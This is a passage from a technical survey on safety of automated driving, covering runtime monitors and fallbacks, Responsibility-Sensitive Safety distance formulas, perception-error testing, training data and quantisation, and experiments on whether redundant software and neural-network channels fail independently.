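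The best monitor setting depends on the rest of the car. If better training makes dangerous errors ten times rarer, harm occurs 10 times in 10 million situations without a monitor and about 21 times with the strict monitor. Developers therefore need to reconsider the monitor's thresholds when they improve the main function. A gentler fallback favors a stricter monitor. If only 1 in 100,000 needless fallbacks caused harm, the strict monitor would be the best of the three options, provided the gentler fallback still handled real errors equally well.

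Werling and colleagues explain that BMW's method accounts for false alarms by setting a separate safety requirement for needless braking. False alarms can also cause less serious harm than a collision. In the simulations in *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer reduced collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

The same formula confirms Mobileye's claim that its pattern is equivalent to two-out-of-three voting for yes-or-no decisions. If the guardian wrongly approves and wrongly rejects with the same probability g, the fallback is wrong with probability f, and the three parts err independently, then c = 1 − g, a = g and s = f. The remaining risk becomes eg + ef + gf − 2egf, which is the voting formula for three channels. The pattern therefore has the same weakness as voting when one cause affects all three parts.

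A monitor's coverage in traffic depends on how common each type of error is there. A monitor that uses the same camera as the main function may catch most planning errors but almost none of the errors that glare causes. A laboratory test with artificially inserted errors may not reproduce the frequencies found in traffic.

### The time budget

A correct alarm only helps if enough time remains to act on it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the time into detecting the problem, starting the fallback and reaching the minimal risk condition. The transition must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can persist before it causes a hazard. For a missed pedestrian, the interval starts when the detector should have reported the person, not when the monitor raises the alarm.

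If the fallback brakes at a deceleration b from speed v, the car stops before an obstacle at distance d only if

v × (detection time + switching time) + v²/(2b) < d.

A car braking at 5 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 19 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 40 m away when the error begins, 1.5 seconds remain for detection and switching. At 30 m, 0.8 seconds remain, and at 25 m, 0.4. A monitor that waits for three frames at ten frames a second and a brake system that needs 0.2 seconds to respond together take 0.5 seconds, which is too long at 25 m. A driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 42 m before braking. Fu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, designs with a human fallback may leave too little time.

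Pulling over takes longer than braking in the lane. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety channel that steers a car with failed power steering onto the hard shoulder and limits braking to 3.5 m/s². From the maximum speed in their model, 33 m/s, stopping at this rate takes more than nine seconds and about 155 m. If the shoulder is too short, the car brakes in its lane. A collision could happen before the car stops, so the fallback also has to avoid collisions during the manoeuvre. It needs a working view of the road for those nine seconds, perhaps just after the main perception has failed. Lodder and colleagues do not count the time needed to detect and classify the fault, because they assume that another function has already done this.

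### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Simplex needs a recovery region, and in traffic this region depends on what other people do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a way to define it called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. It cannot ensure that the car is never in one, because a car with traffic on all sides on a motorway cannot prevent another car from hitting it. The model formalises five rules of careful driving. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. It must be cautious where visibility is poor, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

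The rule for following another car uses a worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The following car accelerates during its response time and then brakes with the least force that the model demands. The minimum safe distance is the gap at which the two cars just avoid touching:

d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½a<sub>r</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>r</sub>)²/(2b<sub>r</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>f</sub>).

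Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a<sub>r</sub> is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b<sub>r</sub> and b<sub>f</sub> are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

As an example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

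- During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 m to stop, so it covers about 65.4 m in total.
- The front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 m.
- The minimum distance is 65.4 − 25 ≈ 40 m, or about two seconds of driving.

Comparing the stopping positions is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

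The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. If the gap later shrinks to the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and then brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum distance is defined so that no collision can happen during this period. If the car has stopped, it may drive off again only when the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked version of this proof for motion along the lane.

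The result depends on the parameters. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum distance rises to 45 m. If it runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the minimum is 65 m. A car following at 40 m and braking at only 4 m/s² would then hit it at about 50 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that assuming instant stops everywhere would make normal traffic flow impossible. They want regulators to set the values, since the choice determines how much risk the public accepts to keep traffic moving.

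### Safety Force Field and reachability checks

Nvidia's Safety Force Field assigns each road user a safety procedure, typically braking to a standstill, and works out the space and time that each would occupy while carrying it out. When two of these regions begin to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to remove the overlap as its safety procedure would. Hanselaar and colleagues consider the method similar to RSS because both derive safe distances from positions, speeds and assumed acceleration. They add that both guarantee safety if every vehicle follows the rules, but that human drivers will not, and that complicated situations can call for manoeuvres the rules do not permit. Fu and colleagues explain that both methods can block a dangerous plan without locating the component that made the mistake.

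A reachability-based check makes fewer assumptions about rules. It calculates every position another road user could reach within the next few seconds, given limits such as a maximum speed and acceleration, and rejects a plan that enters any of these positions at the same time. However, the reachable area grows quickly. A car at 50 km/h needs 2.8 seconds to stop at 5 m/s², and in that time a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers about 8 m. A check that allowed for every such run would forbid driving at 50 km/h past people on most pavements. Developers therefore assume, for example, that people on the pavement stay there, which makes the check practical but weakens the guarantee.

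These checks work best on a plan that already includes an emergency continuation. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a verifier checks whether the emergency continuation of a lane change would conflict with any position a nearby car could reach. If it would, the car does not change lanes. A fallback layer can continue the last planned trajectory, switch to a fail-safe trajectory or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop. The verifier does not check the emergency stop, because rejecting it would leave no other option.

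Even a perfect check proves only the property its designers chose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most checks focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A car that passes every such check could still enter a closed road or run out of energy.

### What if the monitor does not perceive the object?

All of these proofs cover only the objects on the perception system's list. If the list omits a pedestrian, a correct RSS check can approve a trajectory through the pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears on the list too late, there may be no safe response, and even a correct monitor can then only reduce the impact speed. Mobileye states that following RSS leads to zero accidents caused by its driving policy, but it counts perception failures separately. The claim is consistent with the proof, but it is little help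 in estimating how often the whole car will crash.

Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor cannot solve this problem on its own. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough for proof or exhaustive testing), honest (intervening only when there is real danger) and sound (preventing accidents across a wide range of normal conditions). But a monitor that is both honest and sound needs sophisticated perception, which makes it too complex to verify. Their example is a simple lidar monitor that brakes when a given share of the laser points come from close by. If the threshold is low, falling snow triggers the brakes on an empty road, but if it is high, the monitor misses a motorcycle. They classify automatic emergency braking as useful but not sound, because it may brake too late, and RSS as honest and sound but not verifiable, because it relies on the car's full perception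 system.

A monitor with its own sensors and its own perception system can notice a pedestrian whom the main function misses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a separate perception path without AI as a fallback. Hanselaar and colleagues warn, however, that every additional perception system will detect some objects that do not exist, and that a monitor which reacts to any difference between two systems will often stop the car unnecessarily. They describe a design that reduces this problem by restricting the main planner to space that both systems show as free. The planner then avoids the monitor's false objects from the start, so they do not trigger an intervention. This design couples the two perception systems more closely, and the car may still slow down for a false object.

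Like voting, separate sensors reduce the amount of testing needed, provided that their errors are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality in a billion hours of driving, which would take roughly 30 billion miles to demonstrate on the road. They estimate that redundant sensing would reduce the necessary data to about 100,000 hours.

Error margins help when the monitor detects an object but measures it imprecisely. They don't help when it misses the object altogether. In the example above, suppose the front car may be 1 m/s slower than measured and the measured gap may be 5% too long. A slower front car stops in a shorter distance, which raises the minimum distance from 40 to about 43 m. Allowing for the gap error raises the required measured gap to 45 m. With these margins, the proof is valid again as long as the real errors stay within the assumed limits.

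Chow and colleagues propose instead that the complex perception system supply evidence that the road is clear. After filtering out snowflakes, it selects relevant lidar points and passes them to the monitor with the sensor's digital signature, so it cannot add false ones. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled to it without hitting anything. The monitor only has to check that the points are far enough away and cover the lane densely enough, and this check stays simple however complicated the search for evidence becomes. The team tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The car's lidar has 16 rows of beams spread over 30 degrees, so on a real road neighbouring rows would be about 1.4 m apart at 40 m, enough for a small child to stand between them. A full-size car would need a lidar with much finer resolution, and the method still depends on the lidar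 working correctly.

Engineers can also include perception errors in the reachability calculation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) does this for an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. The analysis finds the starting states from which the network's errors eventually steer the aircraft off the runway. A failure detector and a fallback that slows the aircraft reduced these states from about 26% to 15% of the total. But the detector predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines that caused network errors, because the detector's training data contained no such runway. If a monitor has learned components, the proof must also cover their residual errors.

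## Experiments on training, data and other development measures

A monitor that takes its object list from the main perception system cannot react to a pedestrian missing from that list. How often the system misses a pedestrian depends largely on which images developers collect, how they train the network, where they set its confidence threshold and how they convert it for the car's chip. Experiments on these measures typically find gains of a few points in detection accuracy, and sometimes larger gains in the weather conditions that developers trained the network for.

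### From a vehicle requirement to a test score

For the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the development of a camera network that recognises traffic signs. The example begins with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign many times during the approach, so engineers then work out how many frames need a correct detection and how far away the car has to start braking. This leads to three requirements:

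- The network correctly detects a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 m on the planned path.
- It correctly reports no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate still means a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car also has to check that detections persist from frame to frame. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes such component targets already exist, although the other standards do not explain how to derive them for a Level 3 system.

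Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. To calculate it, a tester lowers the detector's confidence threshold in steps and measures recall and precision at each step. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. The average precision for one class is the precision averaged over all recall levels from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The network has to reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

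Hawkins requires developers to justify that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the original requirements. A network can have this mAP without meeting them. For example, a network that finds 90% of stop signs with no false detections, but cannot find the other 10% at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90 yet falls short of the required 95% of frames. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that mAP covers all thresholds and does not show how many objects a detector misses at the threshold the car uses. Developers therefore also need to measure misses and false detections at that threshold.

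### Specifying and balancing the images

The example's data set contains about 52,000 images in 43 classes, with 20% of each class reserved for internal testing. Hawkins sets five data requirements:

| Requirement | How the developers meet it |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera | They use a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are found on UK roads | They remove irrelevant signs, since the images come from Germany |
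| Boxes enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | They train the labelling staff and check random samples |
| Every type of sign has equally many images | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed limits |
| The data cover every viable combination of conditions | They add synthetic images, for example of heavy rain |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The six features form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Just one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take about 74,000 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations are not viable, but a few images of each remaining one would still be weak evidence.

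Balancing the classes in training data matters because training reduces the average error over all examples, so rare classes have little influence. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) uses training images from the driving data set KITTI that contain 14,357 cars, 2,207 pedestrians and 734 cyclists. A network that ignored every cyclist would miss only 4% of these objects. *LTDA-Drive* corrects the imbalance by removing cars from the images and inserting generated pedestrians and cyclists. In tests on another driving data set, nuImages, *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) found that methods able to insert extra objects from rare classes outperformed those that could not easily do so.

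### Collecting rare cases and generating synthetic ones

If a situation occurs once in 10 million km, collecting 100 real examples takes about a billion km, so developers also create examples with simulators and generative models. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, and retrained the detector BEVFormer. mAP improved by 2.1% over training on real data alone, and the result for motorcycles, which are rare in the real data, improved by 4.0%. In another test, adding about 60,000 synthetic roadside signs and warning tripods raised average recall for rare categories by 4.0%.

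Synthetic objects also have to be plausible in the data from every sensor. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates matching camera and lidar data and checks each object's appearance and geometry before using it. The method improved detection of rare classes on the driving data sets nuScenes and Lyft.

More synthetic data is not always better. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) obtained the best results with one synthetic image for every two real ones, and performance fell when the synthetic share became too high. It also cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the best mix was four synthetic images for every real one. A ratio that works for one data set and generator may therefore fail for another. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) notes that few studies have examined the mix systematically.

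*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that warehouse pallet detectors trained only on synthetic images, up to 500 of them, did far worse than detectors trained on 160 real ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones helped, most of all when real images were scarce. Pallets are much simpler than traffic, so the general pattern is more likely to apply to automated driving than the specific numbers are.

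Hawkins allows artificially altered images in both the development data and the verification data. If the same image generator adds rain to both sets, the network may learn to handle that generator's rain, and the test will not show whether it can handle real rain.

### Training for rain and fog

Robust training exposes a network to degraded images so that it learns to rely on features that remain visible. Taylor and colleagues list several earlier results. Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a detector to form similar internal features for clear and foggy scenes. Its detection accuracy (mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100) on city images with artificial fog rose from 18.8 to 27.6. Li and colleagues (2023) refined this approach and raised the score from their own baseline of 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of their reference model.

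Gains on real images were smaller. Sakaridis and colleagues (2018) trained with artificial fog and raised the average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, measured on only 33 real photographs. Liu and colleagues (2022) placed a trainable image filter in front of a detector and raised mAP on real haze images from 28.8 to 37.1. A standard detector trained on the same data reached 30.8, so about 2 of the 8 points came from the data and the rest from the filter.

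Cheng and colleagues also describe robust training methods that provably guarantee the same behaviour for any input sufficiently close to a training example. "Close" usually means a tiny change to each pixel, whereas haze changes pixels a lot. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared robustness to small pixel changes with robustness to haze on images of speed-limit signs. On one image, model 1B tolerated pixel changes three times as large as model 1A did, but 1A tolerated more haze. A guarantee against small pixel changes therefore does not show which network is safer in fog.

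### The haze test

DeepCert is also the method that Hawkins uses to test the stop-sign network. It replaces each pixel value *x* with

(1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*,

where *C* is the haze colour and ε is the haze level. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a uniform surface. The chosen network, Model 3b, keeps an mAP of at least 0.90 up to ε = 0.5, when half of each pixel's value comes from the haze.

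This haze is equally thick everywhere in the image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the Koschmieder model, a standard description of uniform fog, an object at distance *d* has a haze level of about 1 − e<sup>−3d/V</sup>, where *V* is the visibility. A stop sign 80 m away has a haze level of 0.5 when visibility is about 350 m. If visibility is only 100 m, the level at 80 m is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 m from the sign. At 50 km/h on wet asphalt, that leaves about 0.3 seconds to react before the car must brake to stop at the sign. Developers can therefore use the test result to set the ODD only if they convert the haze level into visibility, distance and speed.

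Hawkins wants the network to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but a curve of mAP against haze does not measure human performance. The test method also comes from a simpler task, since Paterson and colleagues used networks that classify small images of single signs, while a detector first has to find the sign in a street scene.

### Calibrating confidence and setting the threshold

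A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its detections are correct, so that 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Overconfident scores can cause errors in the tracking and planning software that uses them. To measure miscalibration, testers group detections by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of correct detections, and average the differences.

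In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested ways to correct the confidence scores of a camera-based detector on nuScenes. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed for similar scores without reversing their order, reduced the calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% when fitted separately for each class. On images with artificial disturbances such as snow, the same correction reduced the error from 13.0% to 7.4%, so confidence remained less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Two methods that build calibration into training left the detector slightly worse calibrated than no correction.

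The correction left mAP practically unchanged, at 38.3, because it adjusts scores without finding more objects. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is no score to correct where they miss something. Calibration therefore helps with uncertain detections, including when the car uses low confidence as an alarm, but it cannot reveal objects the detector missed.

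Developers can also use labelled images to choose the confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues allowed a detector to miss 20% of objects on average and applied conformal risk control, a method with a statistical guarantee. If the detector misses an average share *R* of the objects in *n* images, the method accepts a threshold when

(*nR* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.20.

The extra 1 stands for one more image in which the detector misses everything. With 100 images, *R* may be at most 19.2%. The guarantee applies to new images only if they come from the same conditions.

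On real photographs of bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds met the 20% limit in every condition. At night, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects, and lowering it enough to meet the limit produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. No planner could work with that many, so adjusting the threshold is no substitute for improving the detector. Taylor and colleagues did not retrain their general-purpose detector for driving, and a specialised one would probably do better.

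### Compression and transfer to the vehicle's chip

Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to a smaller format so that it runs faster in the car. An 8-bit format rounds each value to one of 256 levels. This rounding, called quantisation, can change a detection even when the chip works correctly.

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) compared five sizes of the detector YOLO12 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Converting the networks to 16 bits barely reduced accuracy. Converting them to 8 bits lowered accuracy (mAP) from 40.5 to 33.3 for the smallest network and from 55.1 to 52.0 for the largest. On images with moderate noise, the largest network's loss from 8-bit conversion grew from about 3 points to 6. Using a mixture of clean and degraded images to set the 8-bit number ranges brought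 no consistent improvement.

Karimov and colleagues credit the 8-bit format with the greatest speed-up, but in their measurements the 16-bit version was about as fast or faster at every size. On their graphics card, the 8-bit version was therefore less accurate with no gain in speed. A vehicle chip designed for 8-bit calculations may behave differently.

*Recti-Q* (2026) found a similar pattern with 4-bit weights. Accuracy fell only slightly on ordinary photographs, but one network lost more than 4 percentage points when recognising objects in sketches. A check on clean images can therefore miss much of the damage from compression. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to assess how the target hardware differs from the development environment. In practice, developers should repeat the weather and noise tests with the converted network on the vehicle's own chip and measure its response time under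 full load.

### What a passed test leaves open

If a network's true probability of missing the stop sign is *p*, the chance that it detects the sign in all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. After such a result, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The highest remaining value is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a miss therefore show only that the miss probability is below about 0.3%. Werling and colleagues' estimate of 1/1002 for the same result is lower because it is an average rather than an upper limit.

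*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this bound to estimate how many labelled images it would take to prove directly that an automated car is safer than a human driver. Human drivers in Germany cause at most about one death per 250 million km. At one image every 10 m, that distance gives 25 billion images. Multiplying by 3 for the statistical bound, by 10 for a tenfold safety improvement and by 2 because perception may cause only half of the accepted deaths gives 1.5 trillion images. Under these assumptions, which are the most favourable in the paper, labelling the images would cost more than a trillion euros.

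The bound applies only to independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car records about 58 frames of a stop sign over the last 80 m, so a test with 1,000 frames contains only about 17 signs. If errors depend mainly on the sign, for instance when snow covers it, 17 successes limit the miss probability to about 16%, not 0.3%. The requirement for 95% of frames has the same problem. A network that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth meets the requirement, although the car would drive past one stop sign in 20.

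An average can also hide poor performance in a dangerous subgroup. If a network detects signs in 99% of ordinary frames but only half of frames with both fog and glare, and such foggy, glaring frames make up 5% of the test, its overall detection rate is still above 96%. In an extreme case of a misleading score, Paterson and colleagues found that their networks classified a completely uniform image as one particular speed limit, so accuracy for that class seemed almost unaffected by haze even when the sign was no longer visible.

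Testing every subgroup separately takes far more data. If Hawkins's 52,000 images are spread evenly over the classes, the internal test set contains about 240 stop signs for 1,728 combinations of conditions. The separate verification set helps because people who did not develop the network choose difficult cases for this set, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These cases can expose a weakness, but the network's success rate on them does not measure how often it fails in normal traffic.

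### Do separate data and teams make channels fail differently?

Developers can train two channels on separate data in the hope that the channels will fail in different situations. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) supports this for image classifiers, whose errors overlapped less as their training methods became more different, and least when their training data differed.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on simple photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means uncorrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 for the photographs. Changing a network's architecture or starting values made almost no difference.

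A lower correlation does not necessarily mean fewer joint failures. If each network fails with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The networks with separate data were also less accurate. With the average results, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% for the letters, whether or not the networks shared training data. For the photographs, the rate rises from 22% with shared data to 26% with separate data. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar result. Combining the outputs of two networks trained on 30,000 images each gave a success rate of 99.57%, compared with 99.58% when training used all 60,000 images.

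Dividing a fixed data set is therefore a poor way to gain redundancy. Collecting additional data for a second channel may work better because neither network has to train on less data. These experiments used simple images and networks with frequent errors, so their correlations do not transfer directly to rare failures in a car. They also did not compare separate teams, but the older experiments with conventional software suggest that separate teams would still make some of the same mistakes.

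Developers would have to measure the remaining correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even if two channels' errors are completely uncorrelated, proving this precisely enough takes about as many trials as testing the combined system directly. For a permitted failure rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million independent encounters.

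## Experiments on redundant driving and perception channels

Researchers have measured how often separate channels fail on the same inputs when the channels are small conventional programs or neural networks that classify simple images. There is less evidence on complete driving channels. One experiment compared the errors of three driving systems in a simulator, and another tested ways of switching between channels, using errors that the researchers inserted.

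### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of separately written programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification but were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

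The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, this would have happened in only about 126 cases, a figure calculated from the published test statistic. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed in the same cases. One Virginia program failed in 2,297 cases and one Irvine program in 936. They would have failed together about twice by chance, but did so 325 times. Another Virginia program failed in only 71 cases, and two of the Irvine programs also failed in all 71. A majority vote among these three would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

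About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

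Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that how often programs fail together matters, because a voter compares their outputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input. They also found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

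Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failed programs make similar errors, since otherwise no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. In a car, a disagreement can at least trigger an automatic stop, which is usually better than following a wrong plan, though stopping also carries risk.

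Voting still helped considerably in both experiments:

| Experiment | Average single program | Average vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 failures per million | 40 per million | About 17 times |
| NASA | 6,000 per million | 200 per million | 30 times |

The first improvement is larger than the factor of ten that Littlewood and colleagues quote for the same experiment. But if failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about one failure per million for the average vote of three. The actual rate was roughly 40 times higher.

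Ashmore and colleagues describe a later study, by van der Meulen and Revilla in 2006, of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Using different programming languages made the programs more diverse, but the results suggest that having several versions helps less when each one is more reliable. Ashmore and colleagues caution that students and hobbyists wrote the programs in these studies, so the results may not apply to software from a rigorous development process. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

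### Several neural networks for one task

Even the most diverse networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained for the same task had an error correlation of about 0.60. If two such networks are equally reliable, the second fails in at least 60% of the cases where the first fails, so it can catch at most 40% of the first one's errors.

The team also tried to train groups of up to five networks to fail on different inputs by adding a term to the training objective that favours independent errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate.

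Giving the networks different views lowered the correlation more efficiently than the other methods did, though not enough to allow the reduction in testing that independent channels would. Gottschalk and colleagues projected three-dimensional models of handwritten digits onto up to five flat images, each of which served as the input from a separate toy sensor. It is hard to say what this implies for a car. A camera and a radar differ more than two projections of a digit do, but the experiment did not include conditions such as spray or a dirty windscreen.

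Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, moved closer to driving. They used images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and combined two or three detectors that differed in their model or in the camera that supplied the image. For each image, they list every real object and every phantom, and calculate two numbers:

- The upper limit is the share of items that at least one detector gets right. No voting rule can do better, because nothing in the outputs corrects an error that all the detectors share.
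- The lower limit is the share that all detectors get right. A voting rule keeps these results in any case.

In one example, two detectors look at a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The upper limit is therefore 2/3 and the lower limit 1/3. A measure that counts whole images would put both limits at zero, since neither detector finds all three objects.

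The upper limit may be unattainable in practice. If the detector that finds the bicycle also reports a phantom cyclist, there are four items, and at least one detector is right about three of them. The OR rule accepts both the bicycle and the phantom, while the AND rule rejects both, so each rule gets only two of the four right. Getting three right would require knowing which detector to trust for each item. The two limits also give a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian in the lane.

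Nagao and Machida conclude that these measures can help developers find detectors with complementary errors, and that comparing pairs is a useful guide for adding a third. But their cameras all depend on the same simulated light, so the results do not show how often a camera, a lidar and a radar would miss the same pedestrian. To measure that, a developer would have to record data from all three sensors on the same drives and count joint misses separately for each type of weather and each distance. Hanselaar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no method for assessing how much the unknown weaknesses of different channels overlap.

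### Three driving systems in the same simulated traffic

Fu and colleagues compared complete driving channels. They wanted to run several in one test car but did not have such a car. Public road videos were no substitute, because lighting and traffic change even when a car repeats a route. They therefore used the LG SVL simulator and three existing systems:

- Baidu's Apollo 5.0, for city streets, detected objects with lidar alone in the standard simulator set-up. Adding the camera brought no visible improvement.
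- Autoware.Auto, in a version for automated parking, also used lidar, but it grouped nearby laser points into objects with a conventional algorithm.
- Comma.ai's openpilot, for motorways, used a camera and a neural network.

The three systems ran one after another because running them together would have needed too much engineering and computing power. To give them all the same view, Fu and colleagues disconnected them from the controls and had a script drive the car straight across a junction. In this kind of test, called open-loop, a system's decisions do not affect what happens next. They repeated ten scenes of random crossing traffic and one in which a car ahead turned left, all in clear weather with good light. They then compared each system's display with the true positions in the simulator and found 42 wrong outputs.

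| Wrong output | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Phantom object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong class | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 24 |

These totals don't rank the systems fairly. Neither openpilot nor Autoware.Auto was designed for city junctions. Only Apollo displayed predicted paths, so prediction errors could be seen only in Apollo. For openpilot, the researchers counted only objects in the car's path and within the camera's view.

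More importantly, Apollo, the most capable of the three, made errors that other systems avoided. In one scene, a cyclist rode quickly across the car's path. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, while Autoware.Auto tracked it from the moment it reached the junction. In another, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, which could cause sudden braking, while Autoware.Auto measured it correctly. Apollo also wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path. This case is weaker evidence because the other two systems displayed no predictions to compare.

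Fu and colleagues set out to show that one channel sometimes fails when another does not. A single cyclist that one channel missed and the other detected confirms this, but is too little data to estimate how often a second channel would help. If Autoware.Auto had caught exactly one of the two objects Apollo missed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of Apollo's misses it catches would run from about 1% to 99%. The experiment also took place in clear weather, so it did not cover conditions such as fog, in which two lidar systems would be most likely to fail together.

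### Daruma: choosing a channel by cross-checking plans

Fu and colleagues used these results to propose Daruma, the complete design around their cross-channel analysis. It works in three steps:

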